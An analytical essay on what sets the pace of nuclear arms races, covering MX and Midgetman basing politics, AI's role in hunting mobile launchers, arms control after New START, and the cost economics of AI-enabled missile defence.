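The shelter plan came closest to solving the problem on a large scale. Each missile would have had its own 15-mile loop of road in the desert of Nevada and Utah, with 23 concrete shelters along it. An attacker who did not know which shelter held the missile would have had to hit all 23. Destroying the whole force would have taken at least 4,600 warheads, more than twice as many as the missiles carried. Removable plugs in the shelter roofs would have let Soviet satellites check that each loop held only one missile.

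The governors of the two states, a Democrat and a Republican, urged Congress to reject the system. *Two Governors fear the $34 billion system will hurt their states*, in Time, put its cost at $34 billion. The United States could afford that, because it was a little over 1 percent of one year's national income and the government would have spread the spending over many years.

Local residents objected to the project's size. The air force planned to fence off only 33 square miles, but the shelters would have been scattered over about 15,000, with more than 10,000 miles of new roads. An economist cited by the American Historical Association (2022) expected the public to lose access to 25,000 square miles. Ranchers feared for their grazing land and water, and a Western Shoshone group sued under an 1863 treaty. Many residents also realised that the plan would work by drawing Soviet warheads to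 their region. *Citizen Activists Derail MX Missile System* (van Frank, 2012) describes how public opinion in Utah moved steadily against the project, and how the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints then came out against it.

To calm the opposition, the air force considered moving part of the force to Texas and New Mexico, but the idea angered people there too and would have added $3.4 billion to the cost. Congress had repeatedly insisted that any new land-based missile be mobile, but it also passed an amendment that barred the air force from committing to a single way of basing it. According to *Echoes That Never Were* (Pomeroy, 2006), a history of American mobile missiles, the air force had to keep studying alternatives to the system that the president had ordered it to build.

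Reagan had criticised the shelters during the 1980 election campaign and rejected them in October 1981. Two weeks earlier he had held a reportedly bitter meeting with Paul Laxalt, a Nevada senator and close friend, and Jake Garn, a senator from Utah. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that local opposition mattered. Reagan said he rejected the shelters because any system of this type had strategic difficulties, and there was some truth in this. Engineers had not worked out how to reshuffle 200 missiles in less than 48 hours, and Pomeroy writes that the Soviet Union would have known where they were by then. Boeing later estimated that a simpler design would take 12 hours, but nobody built it. American politicians therefore stopped a promising fix that still had a serious flaw.

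### The small missile and the end of the Cold War

After Congress rejected Dense Pack, a commission led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft proposed a compromise. The air force would put 100 MX missiles in existing silos and develop Midgetman, a missile whose launchers would drive out of their bases at 15 minutes' warning. Each Midgetman would carry a single warhead, so an attacker would have to use at least as many warheads as it destroyed.

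Midgetman, a small missile, was so popular in Congress that people called it "the congressman", according to *Bush Decides to Spare Midgetman; Missile Development to Continue* in the Los Angeles Times. The air force preferred the MX, which competed with Midgetman for money, and had flight-tested Midgetman only three times by 1991. The head of the air force said in 1987 that "survivability has been overplayed" and that the real issue was capability, by which he meant the ability to destroy hardened Soviet targets quickly. Congress had pushed for survivability, capping the MX at 50 missiles in 1985 until the government found a safer way to base them.

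Midgetman was also expensive. GAO, Congress's auditor, estimated in *Status of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Program* (1985) that 500 missiles on armoured trucks would cost about $44 billion over their lifetime, in 1982 prices. The force would have needed 20,000 people and, in wartime, up to 28,000 square miles of land. Having to buy a whole missile for every warhead was a bigger reason for the cost than mobility, since putting the same missiles in new, extra-strong silos would have cost $49 billion. Midgetman would have cost about $88 million per warhead, compared with roughly $17 million for the MX in existing silos, although the two estimates do not cover exactly the same costs.

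In September 1991, GAO's *ICBM Modernization* reported that the Pentagon was reconsidering its plans for the small Midgetman missile because of the reduced Soviet threat and the high cost of making it mobile. The government cancelled Midgetman the next year. The 50 MX missiles stayed in Minuteman silos until 2005.

Domestic politics best explains the years from 1979 to 1986, when the threat was growing and money was available, but each branch of government blocked what another proposed. It explains the final cancellations much less well, since almost any government would have reconsidered an expensive missile as its main enemy collapsed. The United States could also safely argue for so long because its submarines were hard to find, whereas a state with all its weapons in silos might have overruled the ranchers.

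The case also shows how leaders can differ over risk. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, warned that putting the MX in silos would leave it vulnerable and might tempt the Soviet Union to attack it. Reagan's administration admitted that silos would do little about the vulnerability but accepted them for a few years to deploy the missile by 1986. Both administrations faced the same Soviet missiles. But Carter and Reagan also differed in party, allies and campaign promises, so an outsider can't tell how much their tolerance of risk affected their decisions.

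### Whether presidents or interest groups drove the race

Brendan Green's book *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) argues that historians have overstated how much military and business interests drove the Cold War arms race. Many theorists thought further competition was pointless once both superpowers could retaliate. The United States still competed hard between 1969 and 1979, which some of them blamed on generals and contractors who wanted bigger budgets. Green reviewed about 20,000 pages of American archives and found little evidence that the military forced the race on reluctant civilians. He argues that American leaders competed because they thought the nuclear balance was fragile and an advantage was worth gaining.

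Domestic politics affected how the United States and the Soviet Union competed. Green uses the term "constitutional fitness" for a state's ability to raise money, direct it and negotiate effectively. American leaders knew their country was good at technology but worried that Congress would not pay for as many missiles as the Soviet Union could build. So they used arms control to limit the number of missiles and kept improving accuracy, which the treaties mostly did not restrict. A government's political weaknesses could therefore slow one part of a race and speed up another.

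Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, replies in a *Book Review Roundtable* introduced by Mahnken that military planners had more hidden influence than Green allows. A 1974 presidential directive called for options that would spare Soviet cities early in a war, to encourage the Soviet Union to spare American ones. The officers who wrote the war plan defined "city" so that the strikes would have obliterated the cities anyway, and civilian officials found out only in the 1980s. White House papers from the 1970s could not have revealed this, which is a problem for an argument based on what leaders wrote to each other. But the episode concerns how officers planned to use weapons, and is weaker evidence about who decided how many to buy.

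Other critics object to Green's theory itself. Perkovich (2021) says in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack* that Green's book attacks a straw-man version of the idea it sets out to refute. In *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), the political scientist Charles Glaser argues that the military could also exert its influence through Congress. Green answers that supporters of the interest-group explanation have mostly assumed it without testing it.

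The MX record contains evidence for both sides. Presidents Carter and Reagan made the main decisions themselves, for reasons they could defend. Yet the deputy head of Reagan's defence transition team was a Boeing vice-president, who argued that it would be wasteful not to make the Minuteman missiles safer. Boeing had built Minuteman and would have been the obvious company to improve it.

### The American debate over force size

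The United States is again arguing about how many nuclear weapons it needs, this time because it may have to deter Russia and China at once. In *Beyond Strategic Sufficiency*, Lyons (2026) proposes planning for 288 B-21 bombers, compared with an official minimum of 100, along with a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines and more spending on warhead production. A middle option would include about 145 bombers. Supporters of "minimal deterrence" would keep a small force that can survive an attack and retaliate, and give up many of the weapons meant for limited nuclear strikes.

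Lyons is a serving bomber pilot who asks for more bombers, as the interest-group explanation would predict. Lyons argues that Russia, China and North Korea could all cause crises at the same time, and that delays to the current programmes leave no margin for error. Someone with no stake in bombers could make the same argument, and Lyons's job has no bearing on whether it is right.

Congress can keep a weapons program going against a president's wishes. The Biden administration tried to cancel the submarine cruise missile in 2022, but Congress kept funding it. In 2023, a commission that Congress had set up recommended studying whether some of the next land-based missiles could travel by road. The proposal reopens a question that the United States failed to settle in the 1980s. If the government pursued it, residents near the routes would probably object.

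### How AI is entering the military

The Pentagon is adopting AI more slowly in nuclear operations than in some other areas. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that it is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, while nuclear operations are "taking a back seat". Some nuclear work with AI continues, such as protecting command networks from hackers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative sounds more alarmed, warning in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI already supports intelligence, cyber operations and targeting around nuclear forces.

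These accounts are compatible. A nuclear commander who never uses AI to choose a target may still receive a warning that software helped to write. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. If so, a military could adopt the software quickly but take years to learn when not to trust it.

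The pattern fits Horowitz's 2018 forecast that militaries would find it easiest to adopt AI that helps people do their existing jobs. However, the slow pace in nuclear command has a simpler explanation. Even a military with no internal rivalries would have reasons to be careful, because mistakes there could be catastrophic and most targets don't move.

Conventional war may prepare armed forces to hunt nuclear missiles more than any nuclear programme does. In the 2026 war with Iran, American drones searched for hidden missiles and tried to destroy them before Iranian crews could fire, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. Officers who learn to find conventional launchers this way could later use the same methods against nuclear ones, without Congress voting on a plan to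 do so. A rival watching the war might also overestimate how much those officers had learned.

### Faster decisions and hidden failures

In China and Russia, a few people can approve a nuclear programme without public hearings or lawsuits. China dug its new silo fields quickly, while the United States spent more than a decade arguing about where to put the MX missile. Central control probably made the Chinese construction faster, whatever the reasons for the build-up.

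China's leaders want to use AI to tighten that control. The military is building networks that combine information from many units, partly so that Beijing can direct operations itself. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests to suppliers from the Chinese military, none of them for a system to make nuclear decisions. The study could not have covered secret contracts, but the result fits a leadership that does not like to delegate.

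Concentrating power also makes failures easier to hide. An official whose career depends on one leader has a reason to report success, and secrecy prevents engineers in other departments from noticing that the figures are wrong. In the United States, auditors told Congress in 1985 what Midgetman would cost and which parts of the design remained unproven. This slowed the programme, but it also gave supporters and opponents roughly accurate figures to argue about. A Chinese or Russian programme might move faster but produce a weapon that doesn't work.

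The evidence for this is much weaker than the logic, partly because outsiders cannot find failures that a government hides well. Russia could not conceal its failed Sarmat test, since satellites can photograph a damaged launch site, but they cannot detect software that mistakes lorries for missile launchers. American secrecy has also hidden failures. Civilians who thought they had spared Soviet cities eventually discovered that they had not. Formal central control does not always work in practice, either. Green thinks Soviet civilians had less control over their military than American civilians had over theirs, so the Soviet armed forces' preferences often became policy.

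### Explaining any outcome after the fact

The most serious objection to domestic explanations is that they can account for any outcome. If the United States had built the MX shelters, a historian could have pointed to Boeing's contracts, a Nevada senator who wanted the jobs, and a president who needed the air force to support an arms control treaty, all of which existed. Because the shelters were never built, historians point to the ranchers and the governors. Horowitz notes a similar danger in explanations based on military culture, since it can be hard to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

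A domestic explanation is useful only if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. In *Roundtable XXIII-11*, Green accepts that the theory will have failed for China if Beijing stops well short of being able to destroy the United States as a functioning society.

The MX case suggests that if two countermeasures offer similar protection at a similar price, the United States will be slower to field the one that needs public roads or new territory. Loading stored warheads onto existing submarine missiles should therefore be politically easier than putting missiles on trucks. If Congress and the affected states quickly approved a road-mobile missile, that would cast serious doubt on the domestic explanation, at least for the United States.

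Adoption-capacity theory implies that militaries would accept AI that helps pilots and analysts sooner than AI that replaces them, even where both work equally well, because replacement threatens careers. Nuclear command is a poor test of this because caution alone would slow adoption there. Uncrewed aircraft for conventional missions would be a better test, since mistakes are less dangerous and the threat to pilots' careers is just as large.

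Leaders' attitudes to risk are harder to measure in advance. A researcher would have to judge a new president's tolerance for risk from earlier decisions, before looking at any nuclear ones, and then check whether the pace changed while the rival's forces stayed the same. The change from Carter to Reagan is close to such a test, but the result is mixed. Within nine months of taking office, Reagan abandoned Carter's plan for protecting the MX missile, but he kept the missile itself.

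## The case that international politics sets the pace

Two states with the same wealth and technology might build weapons at different speeds because they face different neighbours. According to the international explanation, a government adds weapons quickly if it expects a rival to attack, doubts that its allies would help and has no agreement it can rely on. In Richardson's equations, a treaty that both sides believe in would lower both the constant term and each side's reaction to the other's weapons.

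The past decade gives this view mixed support. The four states whose arsenals grew fastest each have a hostile nuclear-armed rival. But Russia had slightly fewer usable warheads in 2026 than in 2016, even though its relations with the West collapsed after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It already had thousands, so fear gave it less reason to add more.

The view can also easily become circular. If an analyst infers how threatened a government feels from how fast it builds weapons, the two will always match. A fair test needs separate evidence of the threat, such as a lapsed treaty or a weakened alliance.

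### How a surveillance system can start a race

Mistrust can grow even if nobody plans to attack, because one state's efforts to protect itself can make a rival less safe. This is called the security dilemma. Suppose the United States fears that North Korea could destroy an American city, so it builds a system to find North Korean launchers before they fire. *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss 2019) summarises Lieber and Press's estimate of what such a system could cover. Twenty radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of North Korea's roads on up to 50 passes a day, and eight drones could watch about 97 percent continuously. Loss objects that Lieber and Press assumed the United States would recognise every launcher its sensors picked up. AI would have to do much of that work.

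American leaders see the system as protection, but North Korean leaders see that the United States could use it to strike first, and no American promise can rule that out. So they build more missiles and perhaps let local commanders fire them without further orders. The United States then faces a larger arsenal that might be used sooner. This seems to confirm its original fear, so it buys more satellites and drones.

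This is a problem for China too, because satellites that pass over North Korea can also pass over China, and engineers could retrain the software on pictures of Chinese launchers. Loss warned that if North Korea's arsenal grew to resemble China's, an American system large enough to threaten one might begin to threaten the other. China can respond with more launchers, India may then respond to China, and Pakistan to India, even if every government wants only to survive an attack.

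The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma eases when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Surveillance software makes this very hard, because the same program could search for conventional missiles in Iran or nuclear ones in China, and a rival can't see which pictures its engineers used to train it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power.

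Reassurance is difficult for the same reason. Karl Mueller, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), warns that foreign audiences can almost always find an action or remark that fits their existing suspicions. He advises a country that leads in AI not to exaggerate what the technology can do for its military. But the US government has little control over how powerful American AI appears, because AI companies attract investment by making dramatic claims about their products. A Chinese general who reads those claims may prepare for a capability that the US military doesn't have.

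### The fear of falling behind

States may also race because they do not want a rival to get ahead, even if none of their weapons are in danger. Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, argues that no technological advantage lasts long, because competitors copy it or develop something better. States therefore have to put much more effort into research to stay ahead and to monitor competitors closely.

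This pressure could keep a programme going for years without results. If the United States pays for research on tracking submarines, China has a reason to pay for it too, even if neither can find a submarine. A government that cancels its research risks discovering a decade later that its rival's programme worked.

The two motives should lead to different purchases. A state that fears for its missiles needs netting, tunnels or more missiles, while one that fears falling behind needs laboratories, satellites and engineers. In practice the motives are hard to tell apart, because a state protecting its missiles also has to study tracking software to learn how to fool it.

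### How small an advance is enough

How quickly AI provokes a response depends partly on an old dispute about what a first strike is for. An improvement that still leaves several enemy missiles intact hardly matters if only a disarming strike is worth having, but every extra missile found matters if it is worthwhile just to limit the damage from retaliation.

The table shows the difference for a state with 100 launchers, each carrying one warhead. It assumes that the attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher and that the outcomes are independent.

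| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose AI raises the chance of destroying each launcher from 90 to 95 percent. An attacker who needs to destroy every launcher will still almost certainly fail, but one who wants to limit the damage can expect half the retaliation, perhaps five cities hit instead of ten.

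The 1991 Gulf War shows how far apart the two standards are. The American-led coalition carried out about 1,500 air strikes against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers in 43 days. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, but a later US survey could not confirm that they had hit any. Most of what they destroyed was probably decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers on the aircraft's sensors. A system that found half of the launchers would have greatly improved damage limitation but would still have been useless for a disarming strike.

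James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AI will not make disarming strikes reliable, because thousands of steps would have to go right at once and nobody can rehearse them on a real enemy. He also does not think an attacker would gain much from coming close to a reliable strike. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. North Korea has a tiny fraction of America's weapons and wealth, yet the United States has been unable to force it to stop its nuclear programme.

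Supporters of damage limitation answer that deterrence may fail anyway. If a president believes an enemy is about to launch, a strike that saves five cities may seem better than waiting. Loss notes that American doctrine includes damage limitation as a role for nuclear forces, and that some scholars think superiority also helps a state prevail in a crisis.

Even Fearon expects rivals to react to small gains. He writes that nuclear history suggests a state will take countermeasures when a rival's first-strike option improves, at a speed that depends on its politics and organisations. A state has to plan for its rival's beliefs as well as its own. A Chinese leader might consider a partial strike pointless and still add launchers because an American president might think one worthwhile.

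Governments have reacted before to threats that were weak or far in the future. According to Loss, China and Russia objected to American missile defences that could not stop their missiles, fearing that later versions might be able to destroy the few that survived a first strike. The United States kept its land-based missiles partly in case its submarines became vulnerable. In both cases, defence ministries might have wanted the weapons anyway and used the distant threat to justify them, so the examples do not prove that fear alone was enough to cause these reactions.

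Some responses would frighten the other side more than the original threat did. Fearon suggests that a state facing near-perfect missile defences could hide small nuclear devices inside its rival's territory. The devices would restore the state's ability to retaliate, but the rival could reasonably see them as preparation for a surprise attack.

### After New START

Arms control is meant to interrupt this cycle by giving each side a reliable limit on what the other has. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, under the treaty's own counting rules. Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without legal caps for the first time in more than half a century (Associated Press, *Trump raised a potential nuclear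 deal between the U.S., Russia and China*, 2026).

In *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good"), Kommersant (2026) reported that Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal in which both countries would avoid anything drastic for six months while they talked. By August, according to Kommersant, there was no dialogue between the two countries. In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time, as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

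The two sides explain the failure differently. Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, told a Russian state outlet that the United States wanted to be free to use its "breakaway nuclear capability" (Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). He probably meant the stored warheads that the United States could load onto existing missiles. Perry World House blames the war in Ukraine and American worries that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small. Both accounts could be true. Russia also had little to lose from its offer, because its newest missiles are late and a freeze would have kept America's reserve in storage.

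President Trump has tried to bring China into arms control. In May 2026 he proposed a cap on warheads for the United States, Russia and China, and said President Xi had responded very positively. Trump, Xi and President Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss nuclear risks, but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). An analyst quoted in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (2026) said China had avoided committing to a three-way negotiation it considers unfair.

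China objects because Russia and the United States each have more than eight times as many warheads as it does. An equal cap would either let China catch up or require the other two to give up nearly 90 percent of theirs, while unequal caps would commit China by treaty to a smaller arsenal than theirs.

It is too early to say whether the end of New START has led any country to build faster. SIPRI's counts date from January 2026, a month before the treaty expired. The Arms Control Association wrote in September that the United States, Russia and China were all seeking to upgrade their arsenals, in part by deploying more long-range weapons. China tested a missile over the Pacific in July, only its third such test since the 1980s. But most of these plans were made before the treaty expired, and China was never bound by it. If the international explanation is right, American and Russian deployments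 should rise over the next few years even if neither country gets richer or invents anything new.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

Nuclear arms control depends on things that inspectors can see or measure. Satellites can count silos. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a harder case from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had a banned missile and a permitted one that looked identical, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. AI has no equivalent, because a data centre looks the same from outside whatever its software is learning to do.

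Better access would not necessarily solve the problem, because the openness needed to catch cheating can also show a rival where to attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman examined this tension in a 2020 article on why arms control is so rare. If inspectors can't catch cheating without learning dangerous secrets, the two sides may prefer no agreement, even if both would gain from restraint.

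In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this to AI. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses look alike and both are spread across much of the economy. International inspectors can visit a nuclear power station and learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but to examine a military's AI they might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the military's plans for using it.

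Limits on software for finding missiles would be especially hard to verify. To prove that its program couldn't find Chinese launchers, the United States would have to show China what the program looks for, and China could then disguise its launchers. China would also have to reveal secrets, because an inspector who counted its mobile launchers in the field would learn where it hides them.

In another chapter of the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes accounting for computing power instead. A chip can carry out only so many calculations per second, and a few companies make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could therefore check how a country had used most of its computing power and reduce the unexplained remainder to an acceptable level. This might work for the largest AI models, but it would work less well for launcher recognition, which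 needs far less computing and could fit within that remainder.

Perry World House thinks people often overstate the obstacles to agreements on AI. Militaries adopt the technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could still influence decisions they have not yet made. Private companies develop much of the technology, so some standards and testing methods are already public, and governments could refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

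States could also limit the equipment that the software needs, such as radar satellites, patrol aircraft and attack submarines near a rival's coast. Such limits would slow the hunt, and other countries could check them by observing the equipment, without inspecting an algorithm. But companies now sell small radar satellites for ordinary purposes such as mapping floods, so governments would have to decide which satellites count toward the limit.

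### Whether the leader would sign

Some people doubt that a state ahead in AI would accept limits that help only the state behind, even with perfect inspection. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives payoffs that help to test this. It describes the view it rejects as a prisoner's dilemma. Each rival gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer holding back together to racing each other. Reliable inspection could solve this problem by removing the fear of being the only one to hold back.

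If the United States leads the race and expects to win, it might value mutual racing at 3.5 instead of 2. It would then prefer a race to mutual restraint, however thorough the inspections were.

The history of nuclear arms control only partly supports this argument. Fujimoto and Benz describe how the United States first tried to preserve its lead over the Soviet Union and reached the main agreements after the gap had closed. But Green's account of the 1970s suggests that a leader will sign a treaty that restricts what its rival does best, as the limits on missile numbers did. Countries that are behind can also refuse to sign. China has fewer warheads than the United States or Russia and has consistently rejected three-way cuts.

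A leader may also overestimate what it would win. Vaynman and Volpe expect major powers to make important advances in AI at nearly the same time, and each would be unsure how long its lead would last. If Fearon is right that the laggard will keep its ability to retaliate, victory is worth less than 3.5. A frightened laggard may also endanger the leader by putting its missiles on higher alert or building more of them.

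The claim is therefore convincing for a treaty that limits only the leader's AI. A broader bargain could offer the leader something in return. The United States might limit the satellites and drones that threaten Chinese launchers if China capped its warheads or agreed not to adopt launch on warning. Inspecting the software would still be a problem under such a bargain.

### Promises about human control

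Governments have made more progress on keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The next month Biden signed a defence law making it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The statement with Xi was not a treaty, and neither country offered the other a way to verify compliance.

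The United States and China began a broader discussion of AI in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting "guardrails", or safety limits (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). They agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Such a channel could help if a program malfunctioned during a crisis and one government needed to explain that it had not ordered an attack.

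After the Shenzhen summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described covers far more than nuclear launches, but Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it would work.

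These promises reduce the risk of an accidental launch more than they slow the arms race. A state could keep all of them while using AI to hunt a rival's launchers, because an officer who approves an AI-compiled list of missile locations is still involved in the decision. The Arms Control Association suggests going further, with talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI from taking steps that lead to nuclear escalation. It also wants states to give up plans for rapid retaliation, which would be easier for states that trust their missiles to survive an attack.

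### France and the American guarantee

Allies, as well as enemies, affect the pace. The United States promises to defend its NATO allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary, and this has helped most of them do without their own. France never fully trusted the promise, and in 1961 President Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether he would trade New York for Paris.

In March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and adopted a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states, Perry World House reports. European governments had become less sure that the United States would fight Russia on their behalf, and Trump's friendlier relations with Putin added to their doubts. The Korea Times reported that the Shenzhen summit in November raised new questions among American allies, some of whom met in Berlin on the same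 day.

The French case is some of the best evidence for the international explanation. The main change was in how far Europeans could rely on the United States. France had not suddenly become richer, and nobody had found its submarines. The case also shows that an arsenal can grow without any new threat from AI.

Domestic politics still mattered, because a French president can order such a change with little interference from parliament. Macron leaves office in 2027, and his successor could slow the plan or cancel it. Building the warheads may also take a long time, in which case France's industrial capacity would set the pace, although the alliance would still explain the decision to build them.

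A larger French force could also affect other countries. Russia has long argued that arms control should take British and French weapons into account, and it may treat additional French warheads as a reason to keep more of its own. Richardson's model predicts a similar effect when a third state joins a race.

### Chip export controls

The United States also tries to slow China directly by restricting its access to advanced AI chips. With fewer chips, China would find it harder to train large models or analyse images of a whole ocean within minutes. If the restrictions work, they might delay the day when Chinese AI could threaten American forces, giving the United States more time to prepare countermeasures.

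Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the restrictions will stop China from roughly catching up, and cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed well with Western ones by early 2025. The restrictions are also poorly suited to the nuclear problem, because China could enlarge its arsenal even if it fell behind in AI.

Export controls could even give it a reason to do so. Chinese leaders may conclude that the United States wants a permanent lead in AI so that it can one day find their missiles. The United States tightened the controls just before the Shenzhen summit, where Trump and Xi agreed on minimum safety limits for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If Mueller is right that actions count for more than words, the controls may have made a stronger impression than the agreement.

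This effect is difficult to measure. China began building its new silo fields before the United States imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, so the controls can't have started that build-up. They could have influenced later decisions, but so could missile defence, Taiwan and many other disputes.

Brundage suggests using access to chips as an incentive. A country that accepted safety standards and inspections could buy the most advanced chips, and would lose access if it broke the rules. This would give China a reason to cooperate that a simple ban does not. But he also raises the possibility of switching off exported chips remotely, and China would be unlikely to let its military depend on hardware that a rival could disable in a crisis.

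## Whether AI could make hunting nuclear weapons cheaper than protecting them

The economic and countermeasure explanations differ most over prices. If AI makes satellites and interceptors much cheaper for the country that leads in AI, that country might eventually buy enough to find most of a rival's weapons and shoot down the rest. But it would spend heavily and gain little if netting, decoys and faster missiles remained cheaper than the satellites and interceptors.

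The usual way to compare the two sides is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends. It comes from Cold War arguments about missile defence, which Pimpale recounts in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* Early on, American planners expected to face only a few dozen Soviet long-range missiles, so a nationwide defence looked possible. By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had hundreds. Sprint, the main interceptor, protected such a small area that a large city might have needed several batteries. The government cut the plan back until it covered only missile silos, and Congress voted to end even that in 1975, the year the site in North Dakota became fully operational.

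President Reagan revived the idea in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative. By 1987 it included a proposal for small orbiting interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles. In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller argued that these would be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that stopping one more missile would cost less than building it. The United States cancelled the project in 1993. *The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) lists eight American missile-defence programmes since the 1950s. The latest, still in service, has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. Firing four at each warhead raises the chance to 96 percent if their failures are independent, but then the system can engage only 11 warheads.

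### How AI could lower the price

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that AI could make nuclear weapons cheaper to hunt than to protect. On this view, a disarming strike has always been physically possible but too expensive at the necessary scale. AI would cut the cost for the country that leads in AI, while a rival without equally good AI would still pay the old prices.

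Aerospace companies spend much of their money on office work. Pimpale found that two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, spent 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on finance, legal work, compliance and business development. The remaining 31 to 51 percent went to making and launching rockets, which includes some engineers' time. Components are expensive for similar reasons. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its camera, housing and processor may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for development and testing, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales.

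Pimpale expects larger savings on military products, because they need more paperwork and staff with security clearances. A government would have to clear an AI system only once and could then run as many copies as it liked.

With costs that low, the leader could build several enormous systems at once. Radar satellites would look for mobile launchers and for the wakes submarines leave on the surface, while satellites with lasers would look for submarines down to about 200 metres. Underwater drones would follow any submarines found. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit would shoot down missiles launched by any forces that survived the first strike. Pimpale estimates that the interceptors would cost about $20 billion, half for launching them, at about a tonne each and $100 per kilogram, and half for making them, at $100,000 each.

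Making a system cheaper helps only if it works. Sanchez's doubts about detecting submarines with lasers and satellites were technical, so lower prices would not resolve them. On land, the cheap countermeasures that MacDonald described would still work against cheaper radar satellites. Interceptors in orbit rely on better-understood physics, so they are a fairer test of whether AI can change the cost ratio.

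### Checking the example

Pimpale illustrates the argument with a $10 million interceptor and a $1 million missile. The interceptor's owner has to spend ten times as much as the missile's owner. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the missile's owner has to spend ten times as much instead.

But that is a hundredfold cut, and the article forecasts that AI could reduce military costs by "an order of magnitude" (tenfold). A tenfold cut makes the interceptor cost $1 million, the same as the missile. If the rival also uses AI and the cost of its missile falls to $200,000, the interceptor costs five times as much as the missile, and its owner is again at a disadvantage.

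The example also assumes one interceptor for each missile. In practice, the interceptors' owner would fire at least two at each target in case one missed, and would also have to fire at decoys it could not tell from warheads. In the table, "the leader" is the side that owns the interceptors, and the $10,000 cost of each decoy is an invented figure.

| Case | Price of each interceptor | What the rival pays for the missile and decoys | Interceptors fired | Leader's cost per rival dollar |
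|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prices | $10 million | $1 million | 1 | $10 |
| Leader's costs fall tenfold | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | $1 |
| Leader's costs fall tenfold, rival's fall fivefold | $1 million | $200,000 | 1 | $5 |
| Leader's costs fall a hundredfold | $100,000 | $1 million | 1 | $0.10 |
| Hundredfold fall, nine decoys, two shots at each object | $100,000 | $1.09 million | 20 | $1.83 |
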